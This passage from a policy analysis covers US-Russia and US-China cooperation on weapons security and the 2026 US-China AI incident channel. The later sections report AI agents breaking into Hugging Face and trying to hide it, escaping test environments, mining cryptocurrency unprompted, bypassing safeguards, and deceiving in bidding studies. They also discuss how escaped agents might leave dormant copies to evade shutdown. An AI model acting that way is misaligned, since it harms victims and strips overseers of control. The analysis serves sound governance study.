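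In November a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute on Yeltsin's orders. According to Kelly, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on, and the commission found nothing wrong. American and British teams were then allowed four more visits, which they made in October 1993 and January 1994, one of them a return to Obolensk. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and the Russians would open those organisations only if the visitors gave up a visit elsewhere. Even so, at three of the four sites the teams found signs of work done after the convention took effect in 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons.

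The Americans and British then turned to the military laboratories, but Russia refused to let them in. Kelly writes that the agreement "failed dramatically". According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the State Department complained in 2017 that Russia's yearly declarations since 1992 had not adequately shown whether it had destroyed its biological weapons or put them to peaceful use.

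### Why were the biological visits harder to accept?

When an American found an unguarded opening in a wall at Obninsk, the United States could pay to fix it. A weapons-filling line at a biological site was evidence that Moscow had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the rules for biological visits, the visiting side therefore handed over a written "expression of concern" listing the features of the site that seemed to break the convention, whereas a nuclear auditor brought a list of equipment.

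In terms of the condition, a rival was much more likely to use what it learned. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that visitors to a military laboratory had an 80% chance of exposing a violation, and that Russia would lose 50 units if they did. Even if there were a 70% chance that the visitors already knew about the violation, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 0.8 × 50 = 12. Adding 2 for embarrassment brings the loss to 14, and the nuclear aid of 1992 was worth 9 on the same scale.

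The biological agreement also brought Russia little. The three governments had planned to cooperate on biological defence and to attract investment for converting weapons plants to civilian work. Kelly says none of these plans went ahead, because the argument over visits took over. American money did reach some civilian institutes later in the decade, but Russia had little to gain from opening its military laboratories in the years when it was deciding whether to do so.

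The West's existing knowledge seems to have mattered too. The first sites to open were ones that Pasechnik had already described. By 1992 Yeltsin could admit that the program had existed without telling Washington much it didn't know, and he could blame the Soviet government. The officers who had run the military part had no one else to blame, and a visit would have revealed details that no defector had supplied.

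Ordinary military secrecy may explain part of the refusal, since the 12th GUMO also kept Americans away from its warhead sites for years. But its generals wanted fences and trains, and they relented after September 2001. The army's biological laboratories kept refusing even after Washington held up nuclear aid in 2002 over doubts about biological weapons (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*).

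These visits were reciprocal. Most of the nuclear inspections were not, and Russians had long complained about that. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. It saw decaying storage bunkers and disused filling lines from the program the United States had abandoned in 1969, and claimed that the Americans had kept a weapons capability in reserve. In 1994 Russian visitors asked to see two Pfizer plants. The company feared for its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly says this alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry. Reciprocity gave the Russians a way to answer accusations and gave American companies a reason to oppose the visits, so it would not have been enough to save the nuclear program either.

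### What China showed the American laboratories

China's weapons scientists let Americans into much more sensitive places than Russia's biologists did, without the pressure of a national collapse. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives an American account. Hecker directed Los Alamos during some of these exchanges, so he has an interest in defending them.

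In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock, which would help American specialists interpret the seismic signals from Chinese tests. In 1990 John Hopkins, who ran the Los Alamos weapons program, led a party of five from the United States to the site. Three of the five worked on foreign intelligence, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that only Hopkins and his wife were really weapons scientists.

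Hecker first went to China in March 1994, partly to find out whether its bomb material was as badly guarded as Russia's. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre in Beijing, he found safety and security practices that were "lax or non-existent". In October he went to Mianyang, in the south-west, to visit the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The facilities were primitive, and his hosts discussed their work candidly.

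From these contacts, Los Alamos had concluded that China's warheads apparently lacked two safety features. A warhead should not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive is accidentally set off at a single point, and Chinese designers did not seem to have ensured this. They also did not seem to use the newer explosives that are much harder to set off. The Chinese raised the possibility of working with the Americans on weapons safety. They disclosed a real weakness, but they were still selective about what they shared. China tested a warhead at Lop Nur during the week the Americans spent at Mianyang, and Hecker did not know about it at the time.

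China did not fear theft the way Russia did. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues said it was not a problem in China. Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material security and related subjects. Hu wanted cooperation in basic science, which would improve China's research more cheaply. Hecker thinks the Chinese had always been more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets.

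A government can let outsiders in without being poor and frightened. Russia seems to have needed both poverty and fear, but the condition depends on the total value of the help, and for China most of that value came from learning. China may also have wanted Americans to see that its bombs worked, since a deterrent depends on a rival believing in it. That would make the visits partly a display of strength, though Hecker does not say so.

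### How the Cox Report closed the door

The US government was wary from the beginning. In 1994 the Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for Hopkins's visit to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused. The State Department limited the new program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker had wanted to start with basic science, as the Americans had with Russia, and build enough trust to discuss warhead safety. He writes that most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea.

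Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides held a week of demonstrations in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how cameras, detectors and accounting could work together to protect nuclear material. That year the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology, and the committee went on to examine the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American submarine warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads.

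In March 1999 The New York Times reported the suspected theft at Los Alamos. The government then dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, and kept him in solitary confinement while he awaited trial. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker nevertheless calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage. Its members included General Habiger, who had toured Russia's warhead stores. The panel found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than copy American ones. But it said that contacts between the laboratories might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation, and asked for a separate assessment of them. Hecker has a personal stake in this argument, but the findings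 give him some support, because the panel accepted that China had spied and still didn't treat this as a reason to end the visits.

Congress and the agencies strongly discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume contact, but General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's warhead research, first wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, could get other officials to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial.

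Qian's demand was partly about honour. According to Hecker, many Chinese people believed the Cox Report, and the scientists who had built the country's bombs found that even their relatives thought they had stolen the designs. The report's accusation was meant for an American audience, but it made cooperation politically harder in China.

The condition treats the rival's decision as a choice between paying to reduce the danger and exploiting the weakness. American officials in 1999 also had to consider what Congress would say about them, and whether Chinese visitors were learning American secrets. We can add a term, H, for what the rival loses by helping, through exposure of its own secrets or trouble at home. The rival should then help only if

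(q − q′)M − C − H > G

With the invented American figures for 1992, this becomes 4 − 1 − H > 1, so the United States would have stayed in the program only while H was below 2. H was probably low with Russia, because the American scientists treated the Russians as equals who had little left to learn about bombs. H was far higher with China in 1999, and the exchanges stopped even though Chinese nuclear sites still needed better protection.

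China's weapons scientists were also working with Russia's by 1993, and a Chinese letter from 2020 shows that they were still doing so. Hecker found little sign that the two sides discussed guarding nuclear material. Russia could supply the science China wanted most, which made it easier for China to hold out for the letter it was seeking.

Work with China's civilian institutes recovered. Before the 2008 Olympics, Americans helped improve security at eight sites that held radioactive material, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Hecker believes China's weapons sites also benefited, through the country's civilian experts, but he can't confirm how much. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), strategic competition has since derailed official contact on nuclear security, although experts from the two countries met at the centre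 in July 2026.

### Pakistan's fear of losing its weapons

Pakistan accepted American equipment but kept Americans out of its nuclear weapons sites, much as the 12th GUMO had in the 1990s. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 on a secret program to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The program paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training. Without access to the sites, the United States could not properly check how Pakistan used the equipment. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials.

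The danger in Pakistan was serious. Militants were active there, and A. Q. Khan, who had led the country's uranium enrichment work, had sold nuclear technology to other states. Pakistan also needed the money. But its officers feared that if the government fell, or looked likely to, American forces would try to seize the weapons. American commandos probably made that fear worse in May 2011, when they killed Osama bin Laden in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad without warning the government.

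Pakistan has far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia, so if the United States learned where Pakistan kept them, it might be able to capture or destroy many of them. Pakistan also had to worry that the information would reach India. Pakistan and the United States were formally allies, but Pakistan risked losing much more by letting Americans in than Russia did.

Washington accepted this and gave up much of its assurance about the results, although for years it had refused to pay for fences in Russia that it could not inspect. The secrecy of the Pakistani program may have made that easier, because fewer members of Congress could ask for proof.

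### When the help itself gives away secrets

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why some offers of nuclear safety technology succeed. His cases include times the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Ding finds that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. To transfer a complex technology, they have to work closely together, which risks exposing sensitive information on both sides.

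Permissive action links, locks that stop a warhead from working until someone enters a code, show the difference. In the early 1960s American officials described the idea in public, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt it. Soviet engineers could design their own locks, so neither country had to show the other a warhead. But a lock is much harder to bypass if engineers build it deep into the weapon. To help with that, Americans would have to discuss how the warhead fires, which might reveal something about each side's designs to the other.

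China's experience fits this pattern only in part. During Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, Chinese specialists asked for help with these locks, in effect admitting that they needed better ones. Agnew relayed the request, but the Energy Department refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. The legal argument seems weak, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and China is a nuclear weapons state under the treaty. Agnew thought the refusal was short-sighted. By 1994 Los Alamos suspected that China had got help from Russia instead.

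The legal objection was stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty does not count as a nuclear weapons state. According to Sanger and Broad, American officials decided that the law prevented them from sharing the locks, and the Pakistanis suspected that any American device would contain a hidden switch to disable their warheads. This case is the clearest support for Ding's argument, because the two governments could share simple equipment such as fences and goggles, which did not require such trust, but not the more complex locks.

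But trust is hard to test as an explanation, because we tend to infer it from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. Trust between scientists was also not enough to open the closed buildings at Sarov, because visitors would still have seen secrets inside.

### The cases side by side

The table scores each case on the terms of the condition. The scores are judgements made after the outcomes were known, so a good fit is only modest evidence for the condition. "Harm from a visit" combines the chance that the rival would exploit what it learned with the damage if it did.

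| Case | Danger the aid could reduce | Other value of the aid | Rival knew already | Harm from a visit | Political cost to the owner | Rival's wish to help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian research institutes and naval fuel stores, 1990s | High | High | Mostly | Low | Low | Strong | Opened |
| Russian warhead storage sites, 1997 to 2008 | High | High | Partly | Medium | Medium | Strong | Perimeters opened late |
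| Russian warhead assembly plants, 1990s | High | High | Little | High | Medium | Strong | Closed |
| Russian nuclear sites, 2012 | Low | Low | Mostly | Medium | High | Strong | Access narrowed |
| Russian civilian biological sites, 1991 to 1994 | Unclear | Low | Mostly | Medium | Medium | Weak | Partly opened |
| Russian military biological laboratories | Unclear | Low | Little | High | High | Weak | Closed |
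| Chinese weapons laboratories, 1980s and 1990s | Medium | High | Little | Low | Low until 1999 | Weak, then none | Opened, then closed |
| Chinese civilian institutes after 2004 | Medium | Medium | Partly | Low | Low | Strong | Opened |
| Pakistani weapons sites after 2001 | High | Medium | Little | High | High | Strong | Took equipment, stayed closed |

Every site where a visit could do great harm stayed closed, even where the danger was high and the Americans were offering money. Sites where a visit carried little risk of harm did not always open or stay open. Russia narrowed access in 2012 because it had little left to gain, and the Chinese weapons laboratories closed to the Americans after the Cox Report, although their scientists still wanted to cooperate.

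## What have the United States and China told each other about AI systems out of control?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither had published a definition of an incident or announced that the channel was operating. Public accounts of their talks contain no case of either government privately telling the other that it had lost control of an AI system, meaning that the system acted outside its operators' authority and they could not promptly stop it. Each government seems to learn about the other country's accidents mostly from companies, victims and outside researchers.

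### The Geneva talks of 2024

In 2023 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping authorised talks on the dangers of AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco. Their officials held the talks in Geneva the following year. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

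This account of the meeting is mostly American, and American officials disagree about what the Chinese were thinking. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". He also thinks loss of control seemed remote to the Chinese because they were less convinced than Americans that companies would soon build AI able to do any intellectual work a person can do. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in such systems as it claims. He says its laboratories lag because they are short of computing power.

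A real incident might change Chinese officials' minds if they thought the danger was remote, but if they suspected a trap, they would stay wary for as long as the United States restricted their chips. Both explanations seem partly right. By September 2026 Chinese officials were warning about loss of control, and two months later they were still protesting against chip controls.

Neither side seems to have admitted a weakness of its own in Geneva. The Americans described a general danger, which was easier for China to dismiss than an accident at an American laboratory would have been.

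That November, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but he says they didn't seem particularly interested.

### Why they started talking again

In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that people in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. The model alarmed both governments, and before President Trump visited Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

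The Americans first presented the talks as a way to stop theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they would help "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. Fear of theft also brought Russia and the United States together in the 1990s. But theft and loss of control may need different plans, because a thief still directs a stolen model, while no one is in charge of a model that has escaped its operators.

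Trade negotiators now coordinated the talks because they already met often, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade questions such as export controls. Export controls had derailed the Geneva talks, but they were now part of the negotiators' usual business.

Then, in July, agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into another company's systems. An agent is a program that uses an AI model and computer tools to carry out tasks with little human help. On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, said that recent escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She did not name the companies, but the publicly known escapes involved American ones. Two weeks later China issued a new safety framework, and the risks it listed included agents that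 deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters review republished by The Straits Times, reports both the statement and the framework. Chinese officials were now treating the danger as urgent, although their colleagues in Geneva had called it academic.

### What did they agree in September?

US and Chinese economic officials met in New York before Xi's state visit and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The American side proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

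Late on 25 September, the last day of the visit, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and the White House said Xi had agreed to use the name. China's foreign ministry still called it an AI dialogue, according to Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel for incidents.

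Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Neither leader seemed eager to commit to much more. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke more cautiously of keeping the technology under human control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

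### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official description on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

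On 16 November the Trump administration tightened its chip controls again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen three days later. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides had by then agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other about incidents. This is weaker than what Bessent had described nine days earlier. He may have overstated the agreement, or the reporter may have described an early stage of it, and it is hard to tell which without a joint text.

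After their summit, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed a definition, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The White House had not released its own account by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

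Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The American broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but is a much vaguer commitment.

The two armed forces have been talking more often. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), their working group on crisis communications met on 2 and 3 November, and they have been negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. Disagreements among American officials have slowed the negotiations. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but the early December reports gave no further details about the AI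 channel.

### What is in writing, and what is missing

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | In published statements from both governments, September 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents | In published statements from both governments, September 2026 |
| Keeping AI under human control | In China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Alerts for "serious" incidents, and exchange of testing methods | In Bessent's speech of 10 November |
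| No autonomous AI in major military actions | In Bessent's television interview only |
| "Minimum guardrails" | In Trump's television interview only, without a definition |
| Which incidents require an alert | Undefined |
| Who sends and receives alerts | Undefined |
| What each side must do after an alert | Undefined |

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach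 both leaders.

The choice of threshold determines which incidents qualify. The July attack would have met Triolo's test, but probably not Chan's, since there were no reports of anything like a hospital closing. Other incidents made public in the autumn would have met neither test, because they affected a third country or did little harm.

Triolo also thinks that before either government could warn the other about an accident, it would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the alerts.

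Nobody has said what a country must do after it receives an alert, including whether it has to answer, help, keep the information secret, or promise not to use it. In 1992 Russia and the United States agreed in writing on audits, liability and immunity before most of the aid arrived. Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable for the AI channel. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

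### How did the American incidents become public?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents tried to conceal what they had done.

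The victim told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI identified the attackers. In that first week, Washington could have told Beijing little more than that someone had attacked an American company. OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers.

In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not help it or any other third country that an American or Chinese agent attacked.

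A company that causes an accident may have to talk about it because its victims already have. American companies also face employees who speak out and executives who publicly call for a slowdown. Reuters found that Chinese companies have not faced as much scrutiny.

### What have Chinese companies admitted?

In March 2026, researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had used some of the company's computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Security systems detected and stopped the mining. In September, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported that agents in its training system had tried to get answers in ways it had not intended and to bypass safeguards. DeepSeek tightened its access controls.

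On 14 October, a research group called Swarmchasers reported that agents running on computers it linked to Tencent's cloud service had repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, from 28 September to 8 October. Two days after the report, Tencent said that agents it was using to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. It said it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and that it was improving its monitoring. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), this was apparently the first known incident of rogue agents that a major Chinese company had acknowledged. DeepSeek's announcement was earlier, but it concerned agents in the company's own training system.

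The incident did little harm. The agents were looking for things like the most-used entrances to parks and zoos. Most of their 2,818 attempts failed or returned nothing useful, though some returned data such as visitor arrivals at Chengdu Zoo. Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had broken through Amap's main defences.

It also raises a problem for the alert channel, which would cover serious incidents involving each country's models, according to EconoTimes. Tencent operated these agents but said the activity did not come from its own Hunyuan models. If a Chinese company lost control of an agent that ran on an American model, or the reverse, each government could reasonably claim that the other should send the alert.

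### Have Chinese agents escaped?

Reuters examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry. It identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents did things such as deceive, copy themselves or test their limits. Most were controlled experiments, and researchers had designed many of them to provoke failures. In one, researchers from Beihang University and other institutions had agents bid for simulated contracts. Agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions, and American models did about as badly.

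Reuters found no evidence that Chinese agents had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Tencent's agents are a borderline case because they reached outside websites in unintended ways, but nothing suggests that Tencent was unable to turn them off.

The absence of evidence is hard to interpret. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, told Reuters that incidents in China might not be publicly reported. Alternatively, Chinese agents may not yet be capable enough to cause them. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, said in September that Chinese developers might need to make further advances before they encountered such cases.

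Chinese regulators told a foreign diplomat in July that Moonshot's Kimi-K3 was three to six months behind the leading American models. If they were right, a Chinese model as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face that month should not have appeared before October. The lack of a comparable Chinese incident before then would be little evidence that Chinese companies control their agents better.

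The regulators were admitting a weakness, but a foreign government has reason to discount the admission. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind the United States and wins concessions as a result. A Chinese official who tells a foreign diplomat that his country is months behind may be giving an honest estimate or hoping to make Washington less anxious.

### Has any government privately warned a rival?

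Neither government is publicly known to have warned the other about a particular AI accident. Officials have described talks about risks, testing methods and future alerts. Some experts thought that exchanging information about recent incidents would make the November talks a success, but published reports of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention such an exchange. There is therefore no known example to show whether a warning would benefit the government that sent it.

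American companies have published detailed accounts of their agents' attacks, but the US government has made no known private report to Beijing. This is nearly the reverse of Russia in the 1990s, when Minatom publicly denied thefts of bomb material while the FSB privately wrote to the Germans about them. China has still learned a good deal from the companies. Wang Lihong could warn about escaped models on 1 September because the companies had disclosed them.

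An official alert would therefore mainly be useful for incidents that companies had not made public, such as an attack still under way or an accident at a military laboratory. A government would also have the most reason to keep quiet about these incidents.

The United States or China may already have warned the other privately without anyone outside the two governments knowing, just as the FSB's letter might have stayed secret if journalists had not obtained a copy.

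## Could a state losing control of an AI system gain by telling its rival?

There is no public example of a state warning its rival that it was losing control of an AI system, so we have to use the condition for disclosure. A state should tell its rival about a weakness if what it gains from help, (q − q′)L + T, exceeds what it risks by telling, (1 − k)eX + S. For AI, most of these terms depend on whether the failure has stayed on one company's computers or has spread to other people's.

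### What help could a rival give?

A foreign government could do little about a failure inside one company's data centres. If a system runs only there, shutting it down is relatively straightforward, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Powerful systems do run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut off the computers they need. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But the company and its cloud suppliers control all these computers, and they could switch them off before their government had contacted its rival. The rival's help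 would barely lower the chance of disaster, so q and q′ would be almost equal.

The other value of the aid, T, would also be close to zero. Russia in the 1990s needed containers, fences and wages, but the United States and China can both pay for their own safety work. China does want advanced American chips, but after the tighter controls of November 2026 a Chinese official would have little reason to expect them in return for admitting that China had lost control of an AI system.

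A rival could do much more once copies of a system were running in its territory. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes that containing such a system means cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The Chinese government could order a Chinese cloud company to delete a copy or block traffic from certain addresses, which an American agency could do only by hacking into Chinese computers. Gruetzemacher therefore expects that governments would have to coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty. He also warns that a system working against its operators might leave dormant copies that start up again when the controls relax. If so, one country that left its copies alone could undo the others' work.

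The rival's help has limits. Investigators may be able to trace a system through its internet address, but finding many copies scattered over home computers could be effectively impossible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests further research into last resorts for such a case, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid. A government is unlikely to do that on a rival's word. The rival's help would therefore be most useful when copies had crossed the border but could still be found.

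The rival could also help by not retaliating. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. The players, who included current and former officials, acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that other countries had suffered similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attacks and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

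The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to respond assertively to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue agents were responsible, the players wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. A Chinese government whose AI agents had escaped would therefore have a strong reason to tell Washington before it decided whom to blame.

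The exercises are modest evidence about a real crisis because each took two hours, no Chinese officials appear among the players, and the designers wrote the scenario to raise the question of loss of control. But the week of confusion was realistic, since OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

The rival would also have to believe the warning. A government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to blame a rogue AI, so by Fearon's reasoning a denial alone would do little to convince the rival. The owner could make its warning more credible by handing over information that a deliberate attacker would want to keep secret, such as the addresses the agents were using and a way to block them. If the block worked, the rival would have some evidence that the owner wanted the attack to stop.

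### What would the rival learn?

Reporting an AI failure can reveal much more about a state's capabilities than showing visitors a rusty fence around a Russian warhead store, which taught the Americans nothing about how well Russia's missiles worked. Suppose a government reports that agents escaped from a company's test by finding a flaw that no human expert had noticed. Its rival then knows that the company has a system that can find such flaws, and that the company's defences did not contain it. Russia first opened the places where a visitor would see little besides bad security. A laboratory that has just lost control of its best model is more like a warhead assembly plant, where a visitor could hardly avoid seeing secrets.

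The rival might try to steal the model. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a computer file, so a thief can copy them without anything going missing. A company trying to regain control of its own agents may also be slower to notice foreign hackers. Asking for help could give the weights away too. If agents have copied them to a server in the rival's country, the owner has to tell the rival which server to shut down, and the rival can save a copy first. The server's address is then as sensitive as the location of a warhead site, but it loses its value much sooner. If Chinese regulators were right that a leading Chinese model was three to six months behind the American ones, a stolen American model would give a Chinese company something it could probably build for itself within six months.

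The rival might also pull ahead, because a government that admits a serious failure would face pressure to pause the project while it investigates, and its rival would not. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. With the two so close, a pause of a few months would matter a great deal.

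Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks of working with a rival on safety:

- The work could make AI systems everywhere more capable, because some safety techniques also improve performance.
- It could help the rival more than the owner.
- It could expose other secrets. For example, to estimate how much damage an AI could do to a country's power or water systems, researchers may need to know how those systems work.
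- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that the two sides build together.

They conclude that it is safer to cooperate on shared protocols and research on how to verify claims about AI than on shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. Their protocols include common standards for reporting incidents, which need not contain secrets because they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

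A standard for reporting incidents is much less sensitive than the reports themselves. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may involve sharing sensitive information. A full account of a real escape contains similar information because it describes what the model managed to do against real defences. The United States and China could therefore safely agree on a form for reporting incidents and still find it dangerous to share a completed one.

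### Would the rival attack the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state would have reason to stop a rival from building an AI far more capable than people. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and every country would be in danger if it didn't. Other states could start by spying and stealing the weights, go on to sabotage and cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

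If this is right, a state that admits losing control of such a project gives its rivals a reason to attack it. Accepting the American offer was safer for Russia in this respect, because nobody in Washington proposed bombing warhead stores over their poor security.

But the argument also gives the owner a reason to talk. A rival that suspects trouble and hears nothing may assume the worst and attack. Proof that the owner has shut the system down would remove one reason to attack. Telling the rival that the owner lost control for six hours and has since turned the system off may calm it, but admitting that the system cannot be turned off may provoke it.

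*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a standoff based on threats of sabotage, such as MAIM, is stable only if states have a good view of each other's projects and can reach them. Security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let in foreign intelligence services. If rivals can see that well, they will probably learn about a major failure anyway, so the owner loses little by admitting it. If they can't, admitting a failure would reveal more, but rivals would also be less able to sabotage the project.

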